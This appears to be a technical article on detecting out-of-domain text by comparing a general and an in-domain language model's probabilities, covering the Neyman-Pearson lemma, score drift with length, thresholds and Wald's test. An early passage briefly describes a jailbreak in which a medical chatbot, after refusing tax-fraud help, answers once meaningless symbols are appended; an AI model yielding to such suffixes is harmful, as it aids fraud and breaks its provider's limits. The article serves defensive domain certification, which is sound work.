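# Likelihood-ratio detection of out-of-domain text with language models

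## What the detector compares

Out-of-domain detection means deciding whether a text falls outside the subject or kind of writing that a system is meant to handle. A likelihood-ratio detector does this with two language models. The in-domain model is trained or fine-tuned on text from the domain, and the general model represents text from anywhere else. Each model assigns a probability to the text, and the detector divides the general model's probability by the in-domain model's. A high ratio is evidence that the text comes from outside the domain.

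*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) introduces the problem of out-of-domain requests through a health service's chatbot for simple medical questions. A user asks it for help with tax fraud, and it refuses. When the user resends the request with a string of meaningless symbols at the end, the chatbot replies with a five-point plan. The large model behind such a service learned from all kinds of web text, including tax advice, so it can answer whether or not the provider wants it to. Even an innocent question about filing dates is a milder form of the problem, since the provider pays for the computation and is responsible for advice that nobody checked. A likelihood-ratio detector can screen either the incoming question or the outgoing reply. It needs a model of medical text and a model of general text, but no list of forbidden topics.

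### How a language model gives a text a probability

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, ask their readers which word is likely to follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Blue, green and clear are good guesses and refrigerator is a bad one. A language model puts numbers on such guesses. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and an autoregressive model goes through them from left to right, at each position spreading a total probability of 1 over every token that could come next. For a text x made of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_N, the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the parts, each given what came before:

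p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

This is the definition of conditional probability applied N times. It does not assume that tokens are independent of one another.

The product shrinks quickly. A text of 500 tokens with a probability of 1/16 each has a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, too small for an ordinary floating-point number. Logarithms solve this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

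log₂ p(x) = log₂ p(x₁) + log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log₂ p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and the sum for the same text is −2000 bits. The sum is easy to obtain because training a language model minimises its negative, and standard software already computes it.

Perplexity expresses the same quantity per token, and a lower value means better prediction. It is 2 raised to the power −(1/N) · log₂ p(x), or equivalently one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 16 means the model predicted the text as well as if it had given each token in the text a probability of 1/16.

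### The log-likelihood ratio, by hand

Write p for the general model and q for the in-domain model. The log-likelihood ratio of a text is

score(x) = log₂ [ p(x) / q(x) ] = log₂ p(x) − log₂ q(x)

and a higher score means more out-of-domain. Since both logarithms are sums over tokens, so is their difference, provided that the two models cut the text into the same tokens. Suppose that the medical chatbot receives the words "File your tax return", that each word is one token, and that the models assign the following (invented) probabilities.

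| Token | General model p | In-domain model q | Difference in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻¹² | +2 |
| your | 2⁻² | 2⁻² | 0 |
| tax | 2⁻³ | 2⁻⁹ | +6 |
| return | 2⁻¹ | 2⁻⁴ | +3 |
| Whole sentence | 2⁻¹⁶ | 2⁻²⁷ | +11 |

The general model gives the sentence 2¹¹ = 2048 times the probability that the medical model gives it, so the score is 11 bits. More than half of that comes from the token "tax", and "your" contributes nothing, because both models give it the same probability after "File". Further tokens would add their own differences, so the score tends to grow with the length of the text. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the length-normalised ratio, here 2.75 bits per token. This equals the logarithm of the in-domain model's perplexity divided by the general model's. On this sentence the perplexities are about 108 and 16, and log₂ (108/16) is about 2.75.

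The general model corrects for text that is hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the domain. For example, the words in "Methotrexate impairs folate metabolism" are rare even in medical writing, so the in-domain model might give the sentence a probability of 2⁻³¹, lower than the 2⁻²⁷ it gave the tax sentence. A detector with only this model would rate the methotrexate sentence as more likely to be out of domain. But its words are even rarer outside medicine, so the general model might give it 2⁻⁴⁴. Its score is then −44 + 31 = −13 bits, far below the tax sentence's +11.

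Papers differ in how they write the score. Some put the in-domain model's probability in the numerator, so a low score means out-of-domain, and changing the sign of the log ratio converts between the two conventions. Some use natural logarithms, and multiplying their values by about 1.44 converts them to bits.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Many functions of two probabilities would put those two sentences in the right order, but the theory of hypothesis testing gives the reason for preferring the ratio. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson distinguished the error of rejecting a hypothesis when it is true from the error of accepting it when some alternative is true. They then looked for the test that makes the second error as rare as possible while holding the rate of the first at a chosen level.

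Put in terms of text, the hypothesis is that x comes from the in-domain distribution Q, and the alternative is that it comes from the out-of-domain distribution P. (Capitals mark the true distributions, which the models p and q only estimate.) Fix the share α of in-domain texts that the detector may wrongly reject. By the lemma, no rule that stays within α catches more out-of-domain texts than the rule

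reject x when P(x) / Q(x) > t

with t set so that the rule rejects exactly the share α of in-domain texts. Taking the logarithm of both sides changes nothing, because it leaves the order of the texts as it was.

The proof is short enough to give, and Stanford's *Simple alternatives and the Neyman-Pearson lemma* (2016), a set of lecture notes, has it in a few lines. Let R be the set of texts that the ratio rule rejects. For every text in R the quantity P(x) − t·Q(x) is positive, and for every text outside R it is zero or negative. So R has the largest possible total of that quantity, and any other rejection set R′ has a total no greater. Rearranged, this becomes

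P(R) − P(R′) ≥ t · [ α − Q(R′) ]

and the right-hand side cannot be negative if R′ keeps to the limit α. Another way to think of it is as shopping on a budget. Each text added to the rejection set costs some false rejections, Q(x), and buys some detections, P(x), and the best use of the budget is to buy wherever the ratio of detections to cost is highest.

The lemma requires both hypotheses to be what Neyman and Pearson call simple, meaning that each specifies a probability distribution completely, with no unknown parameters. When there are several alternatives, the best rule for one may be a poor rule for another. Their own example tests whether the mean of a normal distribution has a given value. The best test against a higher mean rejects when the sample average is large, the best test against a lower mean rejects when it is small, and no single test is best against both. "Anything that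 isn't medicine" is a far more varied alternative, since tax questions, football reports and computer code each have their own distribution and each would need its own rejection set.

The usual solution is to choose one distribution to represent all of them. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, call this distribution the OOD proxy, a term from earlier work by Zhang and Wischik. (OOD stands for "out-of-distribution", which in this literature mostly means the same as out-of-domain.) By their account, even a detector that uses only the in-domain probability has a proxy, because using that probability alone is equivalent to assuming that out-of-domain text follows a uniform distribution, in which all strings of characters are equally likely. Hardly any text that a chatbot receives resembles random strings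 of characters.

The lemma justifies the form of the score, not the performance of any particular detector. It guarantees the best trade-off for P and Q, but a working detector uses p, an estimate of the domain from a finite sample, and q, a proxy that somebody chose. The guarantee also doesn't extend to single cases, and a score of 11 bits is not the probability that the text is about tax. Neyman and Pearson described their tests as rules of behaviour that keep errors rare in the long run, and said explicitly that such a rule does not settle whether the hypothesis is true in a given case.

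### Three ways to get a pair of models

Researchers have obtained the two models in three main ways, and each carries a different picture of what lies outside the domain.

One option is to train the second model on damaged copies of the domain's own data. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this for bacterial DNA. They found that the probability a model gave to a sequence depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which varies between bacteria from 16.5% to 75% and is a poor indicator of whether the sequence contains the patterns typical of the known classes. They therefore treated each input as a mixture of semantic content and background, such as letter frequencies in DNA or stop words in text. The background model had the same architecture as the in-domain model and trained on the same sequences, except that each letter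 had a fixed chance, usually between 10% and 20%, of being changed to another. Enough damage destroys the patterns but leaves the broad statistics roughly intact. If both models capture the background equally well, its terms cancel in the ratio, leaving a sum over the semantic positions. The equal fit is an assumption, because nobody observes which positions are background and which are semantic. The damage rate also needs tuning, on a small sample of other out-of-domain data or on simulated data.

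In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) applied the method to requests typed to dialogue systems. They replaced whole words at random, drawing the replacements from the vocabulary uniformly, in proportion to word frequency, or in proportion to its square root. Both papers put the in-domain model in the numerator of the ratio. The background model replaces the general model, although it is not trained on text from other domains. For the medical chatbot, its training data would contain no tax text, only medical text with some words replaced. It can still give the tax sentence a relatively high probability, because its predictions are less sharply peaked and an unexpected word therefore lowers the probability less.

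Another pair, used by Zhang and colleagues, is an off-the-shelf large language model as p and the same model fine-tuned on the domain as q. They argue that meaningful language is a tiny part of all possible strings and that a model trained on trillions of tokens covers most of it, so it is a much better proxy for out-of-domain text than the uniform distribution. Anyone who has fine-tuned a model for legal documents, for example, already has both models needed for a legal-document detector. Users' questions are often too short to carry much evidence, so Zhang and colleagues also let the fine-tuned model write an answer and compute the ratio on the answer, or on question and answer together.

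Emde and colleagues set a small model trained from scratch on the domain against a large general one, and give the two different inputs. Their general model, with 2 or 8 billion parameters, is the one that writes the chatbot's reply y to the prompt x, and it assigns the reply a probability given the prompt. The in-domain model, with between 34 and 184 million parameters, assigns a probability to the reply alone:

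score(x, y) = log₂ [ p(y | x) / q(y) ]

The detector deliberately withholds the prompt from the small model because an attacker controls the prompt. A string of symbols in the prompt that changes the large model's behaviour cannot alter q(y) for a given reply. The drawback is that q(y) does not reflect whether the reply answers the question, and a reply can be good medical prose without answering it.

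The lemma fits this last pair loosely. The large model writes every reply, including the medical ones, and in two of their three set-ups Emde and colleagues fine-tuned it on the domain too, so p(y | x) is a poor model of out-of-domain text. They use the ratio mainly because it lets them bound the probability of an unwanted reply. Because the domain model is smaller, it will often give even a sound medical answer a lower probability than the large model does. In-domain replies can therefore score well above zero, and zero has no special meaning as a threshold.

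### Measures of success

Experimenters test a detector by comparing its scores on texts known to be in-domain with its scores on texts known to be out-of-domain. For example, three medical texts might score −13, −4 and 2 bits, and three non-medical texts 1, 6 and 11 bits.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random out-of-domain text scores higher than a random in-domain one. These six texts form nine such pairs, and the out-of-domain text scores higher in all of them except 1 against 2, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score in-domain texts higher than out-of-domain ones. The AUROC doesn't depend on a decision threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but less informative about deployment, where somebody has to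 choose a threshold.

The false rejection rate, the share of in-domain texts that the detector rejects, depends on the boundary. With the boundary at 0, the detector rejects one of the three medical texts and all three of the others. With the boundary at 5, it rejects no medical texts but accepts one of the others. Experimenters often fix the false rejection rate in advance, at 10% for instance, and report how many out-of-domain texts the detector rejects at that setting.

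FPR95 is the false positive rate when the detector's threshold is set to catch 95% of the positive class, so lower is better. Ren and colleagues use 80% instead of 95%. The reader has to check which class counts as positive, because the two choices can give quite different numbers. If out-of-domain texts are the positive class, FPR95 is the share of in-domain texts wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of out-of-domain texts. If in-domain texts are the positive class, it is the share of out-of-domain texts wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of in-domain texts.

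The denominator of the false positive rate can also cause confusion. With out-of-domain as the positive class, the standard definition is the fraction of in-domain texts that are flagged. Gangal and colleagues, who use that convention, describe it as the fraction of flagged texts that are in-domain. Suppose medical text is in-domain, and a detector flags 50 of 1,000 medical texts and 95 of 100 tax texts. Its false positive rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%, by the standard definition, but 50 out of 145, or 34%, by their wording.

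These numbers also depend on how much the outside texts differ from the domain. Zhang and colleagues follow a common division into near-OOD and far-OOD text. Near-OOD text differs from the domain only in meaning, and they produce it by treating some classes of a dataset as the domain and the rest as outside it. Far-OOD text also differs in style, source or format, and they produce it by pairing two separate datasets. The health chatbot could receive both kinds of text about tax. A page of the tax code pasted into the chat is far OOD, while a tax question from a patient, typed in the same tone and at the same length as that patient's medical questions, is much nearer. Far-OOD text gives a detector more evidence, since layout and phrasing can raise the score in addition to topic.

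## How the log-likelihood ratio grows with text length

"File your tax return" scored 11 bits over four tokens, an average of 2.75 bits per token. At that average, a 400-token page of tax advice would score about 1,100 bits. The score of a page of medical text also moves away from zero as the text gets longer, but at its own rate and often in the other direction. The drift is the average amount that each additional token adds to the log-likelihood ratio.

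### The drift formula

Write dᵢ for the number of bits that token i contributes to the score:

dᵢ = log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − log₂ q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The score of a text of N tokens is d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N. Let S be the source of the text, which may be the in-domain distribution Q, the out-of-domain distribution P or anything else, and take the average over all the texts that S might produce. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, even when the terms depend on one another, so

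mean score = N × drift

where the drift is the mean of dᵢ over texts and positions. The mean score grows in a straight line if the drift stays about the same as N increases.

The cross-entropy H(S, m) of a model m on the source S is the mean of −log₂ m(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over text from S. It is the logarithm of the model's perplexity, measured on the source as a whole instead of on one text. Taking the mean of each half of dᵢ gives

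drift on S = H(S, q) − H(S, p)

The drift is therefore positive when the general model predicts text from S better, and negative when the in-domain model does. The formula has no term for whether S is in-domain, so even in-domain text has a positive drift if the general model predicts it better.

Each cross-entropy has two parts. One is the entropy rate h(S), the unpredictability per token that would remain even for a perfect model of S. The other is the divergence D(S‖m), the extra bits per token that m costs because it differs from S. (D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here as a rate per token.) *Entropy Rates and Asymptotic Equipartition*, a chapter of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, states this split as a theorem about long texts. The entropy rate is the same for both models, so it cancels:

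drift on S = D(S‖q) − D(S‖p)

This is the general form of the correction in the methotrexate example.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the growth with an artificial example in which each model's token probabilities are constant within a text. The general model gives each token a probability of 0.1 in any text. The in-domain model gives each token 0.05 if the text is in-domain and 0.01 if it is out-of-domain. In bits, the general model's cross-entropy is 3.32, and the in-domain model's is 4.32 on in-domain text and 6.64 on out-of-domain text. Subtracting the general model's cross-entropy from the in-domain model's gives a drift of 1 bit per token on in-domain text and 3.32 bits per token on out-of-domain text.

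| Tokens N | In-domain score (bits) | Out-of-domain score (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.32 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 3 | 9.97 | 6.97 |
| 10 | 10 | 33.2 | 23.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 332 | 232 |

At any given length, the out-of-domain text scores higher than the in-domain text, and the gap grows by 2.32 bits with each token. But an in-domain text of 10 tokens scores slightly higher than an out-of-domain text of 3 tokens, so no fixed cut-off on the total score can separate the two classes at all lengths.

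Real replies roughly follow the same pattern. Emde and colleagues plotted the scores of replies from their medical question-answering model. The scores visibly depended on length, and dividing them by length made in-domain and out-of-domain replies linearly separable. Emde and colleagues also plotted the two models' log-probabilities separately. Both fell roughly linearly as replies got longer, and the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain replies widened under both models.

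### When the drifts have opposite signs

Suppose that the two models were perfect, with p equal to P and q equal to Q. A perfect model has no divergence from its own source, so one term of the formula vanishes each time:

drift on out-of-domain text = D(P‖Q)

drift on in-domain text = −D(Q‖P)

A divergence is never negative, so out-of-domain scores rise and in-domain scores fall. This is the situation that the Neyman-Pearson lemma describes.

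The two rates usually differ in size. In a toy case, each token is either a medical word or some other word, independently of the rest. Medical words make up half the tokens in medical text and one in eight elsewhere. A medical word then adds log₂ (0.125/0.5) = −2 bits to the log-likelihood ratio, and any other word adds log₂ (0.875/0.5) = +0.81 bits. The average is −0.60 bits per token in medical text and +0.46 in other text. The ratio moves away from zero faster in medical text because medical words carry the strongest evidence and are much more common there.

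### When both drifts are positive

Both drifts are positive in the example with 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. They are likely also positive for the medical chatbot, whose in-domain model is much smaller than the general model and isn't given the prompt. Emde and colleagues' in-domain model for Shakespeare has 33.7 million parameters. Nearly 33 million of them are in the vocabulary table, which represents each of about 256,000 tokens with 128 numbers. The model it is compared with has 2 billion parameters and was also fine-tuned on Shakespeare.

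For replies that the general model writes itself, a positive drift is a mathematical necessity. Consider the moment before it picks token i of a reply y to a prompt x. It draws each possible token v with probability p(v | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), so the expected value of dᵢ is

Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) · log₂ [ p(v | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / q(v | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ]

which is a Kullback-Leibler divergence and so cannot be negative. The argument works for a reply about tax and equally for a reply about asthma. It requires only that the model samples from the same probabilities that the detector uses, as it does in the medical set-up. What distinguishes the tax reply is that the two models disagree more at each step, which makes its drift larger.

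Individual replies can still score below zero, but seldom far below. The inverse ratio q(y)/p(y | x), averaged over the replies that the general model might write, is at most 1. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its mean, so the chance of a score of −t bits or lower is at most 2⁻ᵗ. For example, at most about one reply in a thousand scores −10 bits or lower, regardless of topic or length.

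The prompt's contribution differs from the contribution of model size, because it runs out. Let p̄(y) be the probability of the reply averaged over all the prompts that users send, and split the score in two:

log₂ [ p(y | x) / q(y) ] = log₂ [ p(y | x) / p̄(y) ] + log₂ [ p̄(y) / q(y) ]

The first part is the log-likelihood gained from knowing the prompt. If a share w of all prompts are exactly x, then p̄(y) is at least w · p(y | x), so the first part is at most log₂ (1/w). For a prompt with w = 2⁻⁶⁰, that limit is 60 bits regardless of the reply's length, which is 2 bits per token for a 30-token reply and 0.06 for a 1,000-token reply. The second part has no such limit, because a weaker model can lose a little log-likelihood at every token.

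Emde and colleagues' measurements fit this account. On reference answers to medical and non-medical questions, a cut-off of 5.35 bits per token separated the two classes best, far above the cut-off of zero that would separate drifts of opposite sign. They also compared in-domain models with 27, 60 and 184 million parameters, and found that the larger models allowed a lower cut-off at the same false rejection rate. They attribute this to better prediction of in-domain text. In the formula, a larger in-domain model lowers H(Q, q) and therefore the in-domain drift.

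### The spread around the straight line

The mean score is a reliable guide to a single text's score only if scores stay close to the mean. If the contributions dᵢ are independent with standard deviation σ, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the score is σ√N. The mean grows faster, in proportion to N. Dividing the score by N therefore gives a length-normalised ratio whose mean stays constant while its standard deviation shrinks as 1/√N.

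In the toy case with medical words, σ is 1.40 bits for medical text and 0.93 for other text. The scores are as follows, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Tokens N | Medical text (bits) | Other text (bits) | Medical text, per token | Other text, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.4 ± 2.8 | 1.8 ± 1.9 | −0.60 ± 0.70 | 0.46 ± 0.46 |
| 100 | −60 ± 14 | 46 ± 9 | −0.60 ± 0.14 | 0.46 ± 0.09 |
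| 10,000 | −5,963 ± 140 | 4,564 ± 93 | −0.60 ± 0.01 | 0.46 ± 0.01 |

At four tokens the two classes overlap heavily, and at a hundred they hardly touch.

Tokens in real text are far from independent, but part of the argument still holds. We can split each dᵢ into its expected value given the earlier tokens, mᵢ, and a surprise, dᵢ − mᵢ. The surprise has a mean of zero whatever the earlier tokens are, so surprises at different positions are uncorrelated and their variances add, as in the independent case. If every surprise is between −B and B bits, their sum has a standard deviation of at most B√N.

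*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a result for a single model scoring text it generated. As the text gets longer, the logarithm of its perplexity comes arbitrarily close, with high probability, to the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions. The proof doesn't assume that the text's statistics stay the same throughout, but it does require a minimum token probability, such as 10⁻¹⁰, to keep every log-probability finite.

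Mudireddy and colleagues also use Chebyshev's inequality to give a bound for finite lengths. The chance of a deviation larger than α standard deviations is at most 1/α². They derive this informally, treating the tokens as independent, and they measure the standard deviation along the text in question, so it is also random. The safe version of the bound uses the variance averaged over all texts the model might write.

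The argument so far covers only the surprises, but the expected parts m₁, m₂, …, m_N can vary too. They might be high in a run of technical sentences and low in a run of small talk. If such runs are short compared with the text, distant positions are nearly unrelated, which statisticians call weak dependence. The variance of the total then still grows in proportion to N, and the square-root rule holds. The rule fails if the values are high throughout one text and low throughout another.

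### The ergodic theorem behind the drift

The classical result about averages along a single long text is the Shannon-McMillan-Breiman theorem. For a stationary, ergodic source with a finite set of tokens, it says that

−(1/N) · log₂ S(x₁, …, x_N) → h(S)

with probability 1. Stationary means that the statistics are the same at every position. Ergodic means that one endless text from the source would display all of the source's statistics, so that an average along the text equals an average over all texts.

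A detector needs the relative-entropy version, which compares the source with a reference model M:

(1/N) · log₂ [ S(x₁, …, x_N) / M(x₁, …, x_N) ] → D(S‖M)

Here M must be a finite-order Markov model, meaning that it predicts each token from a fixed number of preceding tokens, using the same rule throughout the text. It must also give nonzero probability to every text S can produce. Barron proved the long-conjectured convergence with probability 1 for stationary sources in *The Strong Ergodic Theorem for Densities* (1985). Algoet and Cover gave an elementary proof in *A Sandwich Proof of the Shannon-McMillan-Breiman Theorem* (1988).

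The first theorem is difficult to prove because the probability of token 1,000 depends on 999 earlier tokens and the probability of token 1,001 on 1,000, so the terms in the average are not values of one fixed function. Algoet and Cover compare the source with an approximation that uses only the previous k tokens and with the source's own probability given an infinite past. The ordinary ergodic theorem gives the limit of each. The likelihood ratios between the true probability and these two have a mean of at most 1, so by Markov's inequality they cannot keep growing exponentially. The long-run log-probability per token must therefore lie between the two limits, and the gap between them shrinks to zero as k increases.

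Applying the relative-entropy version once with the in-domain model as M and once with the general model, then subtracting, gives

(1/N) · score → D(S‖q) − D(S‖p)

This is the drift formula again, but now for almost every individual text instead of for the mean over texts.

Language models formally satisfy the Markov condition. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) shows that an autoregressive model with a finite vocabulary and a context window of K tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are the token sequences of length up to K. Once the window is full, each new token displaces the oldest one. But a medical answer of a few dozen tokens never fills a window of several thousand, so each prediction depends on all the preceding text, and the theorem describes a regime that the answer never reaches. For texts of ordinary length, the evidence for a steady drift comes from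 plots like those of Emde and colleagues.

The conditions on the source are harder to meet. Documents have openings and endings, so their statistics vary with position. Algoet and Cover's proof allows some of this variation, because it extends to sources whose averages converge, under an extra technical condition. Ergodicity is a bigger problem. Suppose the medical domain mixes cardiology reports with questions about skin creams, and each text is entirely one or the other. Algoet and Cover show that the length-normalised ratio still converges for a source like this, but the limit can differ from text to text.

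These differences change how the spread grows. If the drift varies between texts with a standard deviation of τ, and the scores around each text's own line have a spread of σ√N, then

variance of the score = σ²N + τ²N²

With σ = 1.4 and τ = 0.2 bits, the second term overtakes the first at 49 tokens. Beyond that, the total spread grows almost in proportion to N, and the spread of the length-normalised ratio levels off near 0.2 bits per token instead of shrinking towards zero. A longer text therefore improves the estimate of its own drift but does not bring that drift closer to the class average.

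The theorem doesn't establish how fast the ratio converges, even for an ergodic source, so the square-root rule needs stronger assumptions. *On concentration inequalities and their applications for Gibbs measures in lattice systems* (2016) derives bounds on the fluctuations for Gibbs measures, a class of distributions from statistical physics. The Markov condition can't simply be dropped either. *Two divergence-rate counterexamples* (1993) constructs a pair of ergodic processes whose divergence per token never converges, with a lower limit of zero and an upper limit of infinity. The processes in its other pair differ but have a divergence rate of zero, so the evidence that distinguishes them grows more slowly than the length of the text.

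### Where real text leaves the straight line

**Opening tokens.** A model has little context at the start of a text, and in the chatbot's case the small model doesn't even have the question. In the tests on Shakespeare and computer-science newsgroups, Emde and colleagues used the first 128 tokens of a passage as the prompt and scored the next 128, so the small model didn't see the first half. The missing context adds a roughly fixed amount, a, to the score, which is then closer to a + N × drift. With a = 8 bits and a drift of 1 bit per token, a text of 3 tokens averages 3.67 bits per token and a text of 100 tokens averages 1.08. The short text would look more out-of-domain than the out-of-domain text in the 0.1/0.05/0.01 example.

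Training can reduce this problem. For the medical set-up, Emde and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on answers without their questions, so it learned how answers begin. They also focused on answers of at least 10 tokens, mainly because shorter ones can be ambiguous. For example, "10 million people every year" could answer a question about geography or about a disease.

**Repetition.** Some of the newsgroup data and out-of-domain test texts repeated a phrase such as "Nanaimo British Columbia" over and over, and these sequences received the highest probabilities under both models. Once both models can predict the next word almost perfectly, each further token adds close to zero bits and the score stops growing. If 20 tokens of out-of-domain text contribute 3.32 bits each and 180 repeated tokens contribute nothing, the average is 0.33 bits per token, which is lower than the average for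 the in-domain text in the same example.

**Copied passages.** Copying raises the score when only the general model has the original in its prompt. Emde and colleagues consider the reply "The cow drinks milk" to three prompts. The general model gives it the highest probability after an instruction to repeat that sentence, a lower one after "What does a cow drink?" and the lowest after "Which animal drinks milk?" The in-domain model does not receive the prompt and gives the reply the same probability each time, so the score is highest when the reply is a copy. A passage that the general model has memorised from its training data, such as a well-known poem, would also raise the score. If both models have memorised the passage, as they might a standard medical disclaimer, it adds almost nothing to the score.

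**Changes of topic.** When a text changes subject, its drift changes and its line bends. With the drifts from the 0.1/0.05/0.01 example, 100 tokens of medical advice followed by 50 tokens on tax score 100 + 166 = 266 bits, or 1.77 bits per token. This average lies between the drifts of the two classes and doesn't show that a third of the text is out-of-domain.

**Growing context.** Both models have more context to predict from as a text gets longer. Dębowski (2015) discusses a hypothesis that the information in natural-language text grows only as about the 0.37th power of its length, so a text 100 times as long would contain roughly five and a half times as much. The entropy per token would then tend to zero. That alone wouldn't make the log-likelihood ratio grow nonlinearly, because the source's entropy cancels out of the ratio's expected growth per token. But a model that makes better use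 of the earlier text can gain a larger advantage as the text goes on, and the differences between the models shrink if both approach near-perfect prediction.

Language models mark the end of a text with a special token, and including it adds one more term to the log-likelihood ratio. If the general model gives a probability of 1/2 to stopping after a short answer, and a domain model trained on longer answers gives 1/64, the end token adds 5 bits in favor of the general model. That is a lot for a 5-token answer but negligible for a 500-token one. An excerpt cut off after a fixed number of tokens usually has no such term, so its score should be compared with those of complete texts only after allowing for the difference.

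The per-token differences dᵢ are defined only when both models split the text into the same tokens. If one model treats "methotrexate" as a single token and the other splits it into four, there are no matching log-probabilities to subtract. The log-probabilities of the whole text can still be subtracted, but N is ambiguous. A score of 100 bits is 1 bit per token if divided by the general model's 100 tokens, but 0.77 if divided by the in-domain model's 130. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes instead removes this ambiguity. Emde and colleagues avoided the problem in the Shakespeare and newsgroup set-ups by giving the small model the large model's tokenizer.

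## Where the decision boundary must lie

The detector rejects a text when its score is above the decision boundary. The simplest boundary is a single number for all texts, but if the score rises with text length in both classes, a single number sorts texts largely by length.

### A fixed threshold with two positive drifts

In the 0.1/0.05/0.01 example, the score drifts upward by 1 bit per token on in-domain text and 3.32 bits per token on out-of-domain text. With a threshold of 10 bits, the detector rejects every in-domain text longer than 10 tokens. It also accepts out-of-domain texts of 3 tokens or fewer, because 3 tokens score only 9.97 bits. It classifies both kinds of text correctly only when they are 4 to 10 tokens long.

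Raising the threshold moves this window. At 100 bits, the detector classifies texts of 31 to 100 tokens correctly in both classes, but it now accepts a 30-token paragraph of tax advice. At any threshold, the longest text in the window is at most 3.32 times as long as the shortest, because 3.32 is the ratio of the two drifts.

A boundary of kN, which grows with the text, avoids this. In-domain text scores N bits and out-of-domain text 3.32N, so any k between 1 and 3.32 separates the classes at every length. Since N is positive, we can divide both sides of the rule by it:

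log₂ [ p(x) / q(x) ] > kN  ⇔  (1/N) · log₂ [ p(x) / q(x) ] > k

The expression on the right compares the length-normalised ratio with a constant, so the two rules make the same decision about every text. With k = 2, the detector rejects a text when the geometric mean of the general model's token probabilities is more than four times that of the in-domain model's.

The choice of score also affects the AUROC. An AUROC computed on total scores summarises how well fixed thresholds work, while one computed on length-normalised scores summarises how well thresholds of the form kN work. On texts of mixed length, the two can differ a great deal even with the same models and texts.

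### When a fixed threshold is enough

Whether the decision boundary must grow with text length depends on the signs of the ratio's drifts for in-domain and out-of-domain text. A fixed threshold t is equivalent to a threshold of t/N on the length-normalised ratio, and t/N approaches zero as the text length N grows. A fixed threshold can therefore separate long texts if the ratio drifts down for in-domain text and up for out-of-domain text. If both drifts are positive, the detector eventually rejects everything, and if both are negative, it eventually accepts everything.

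The toy case with medical words meets the condition. At 100 tokens, its average scores are −60 and +46 bits, so a threshold of 10 bits separates them. That threshold is useless for very short texts because each non-medical word adds only 0.81 bits. Even a text with no medical words needs at least 13 tokens to reach 10 bits.

This also explains why the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which prescribes a single t, doesn't contradict the case for a growing boundary. The lemma concerns the true distributions, whose ratio drifts in opposite directions on in-domain and out-of-domain text. Only the in-domain model has to be exact for a fixed threshold to keep false rejections rare. If q equals Q, the average of p(x)/q(x) over in-domain texts is the sum of p(x) over those texts, which is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, at most one in-domain text in 2ᵗ can then score t bits or more. A threshold of 10 bits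 would falsely reject at most 0.1% of in-domain texts, at any length and with any general model. In the 0.1/0.05/0.01 example, the same threshold rejects all in-domain texts longer than 10 tokens because the in-domain model predicts its own domain worse than the general model does.

Zhang and colleagues pair a model fine-tuned on the domain with the same model before fine-tuning, and this pair has a better chance of meeting the condition. Fine-tuning should improve the prediction of in-domain text, so the in-domain drift should be negative. The sign of the out-of-domain drift is less certain, because fine-tuning on patients' questions might also improve the prediction of tax questions written in the same tone, which would make both drifts negative.

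### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, uses constant boundaries and lets the amount of evidence vary. Applied to text, it adds up the log-likelihood ratio one token at a time. It stops and declares the text out-of-domain when the score reaches an upper boundary, stops and declares it in-domain when the score reaches a lower one, and reads another token otherwise. For a false rejection rate α and a miss rate β (the share of out-of-domain texts that it accepts), Wald's approximate boundaries are

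upper = log₂ [ (1 − β) / α ]  and  lower = log₂ [ β / (1 − α) ]

With both error rates at 5%, these are +4.25 and −4.25 bits.

If the test stops at the upper boundary, the text is at least A times as probable under P as under Q, where A is 2 raised to the power of the boundary. The total probability of stopping there is 1 − β under P and α under Q, so 1 − β is at least A·α. The upper boundary is therefore at most log₂((1 − β)/α), whatever the length of the text.

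In the toy case, the test needs an average of about 6 tokens to reach a decision on in-domain text and about 8 on out-of-domain text. These figures ignore the overshoot when the last token carries the score past the boundary, so the real averages are somewhat higher. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, for independent observations, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. But a detector that receives a complete four-token question has no fifth token to read, so it must decide from weak evidence or abstain.

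With drifts of 1 and 3.32 bits, Wald's test fails the same way a fixed threshold does. An in-domain text crosses +4.25 at its fifth token, so the test declares it out-of-domain. Subtracting k = 2 bits from each token's contribution makes the drifts opposite in sign again, at −1 and +1.32. On a plot of the original score against length, the constant boundaries become two parallel lines with slope 2. Wald's formulas no longer give the error rates, because the adjusted score is not the logarithm of a true likelihood ratio, so the distance between the lines must be set from data.

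### Allowing for noise

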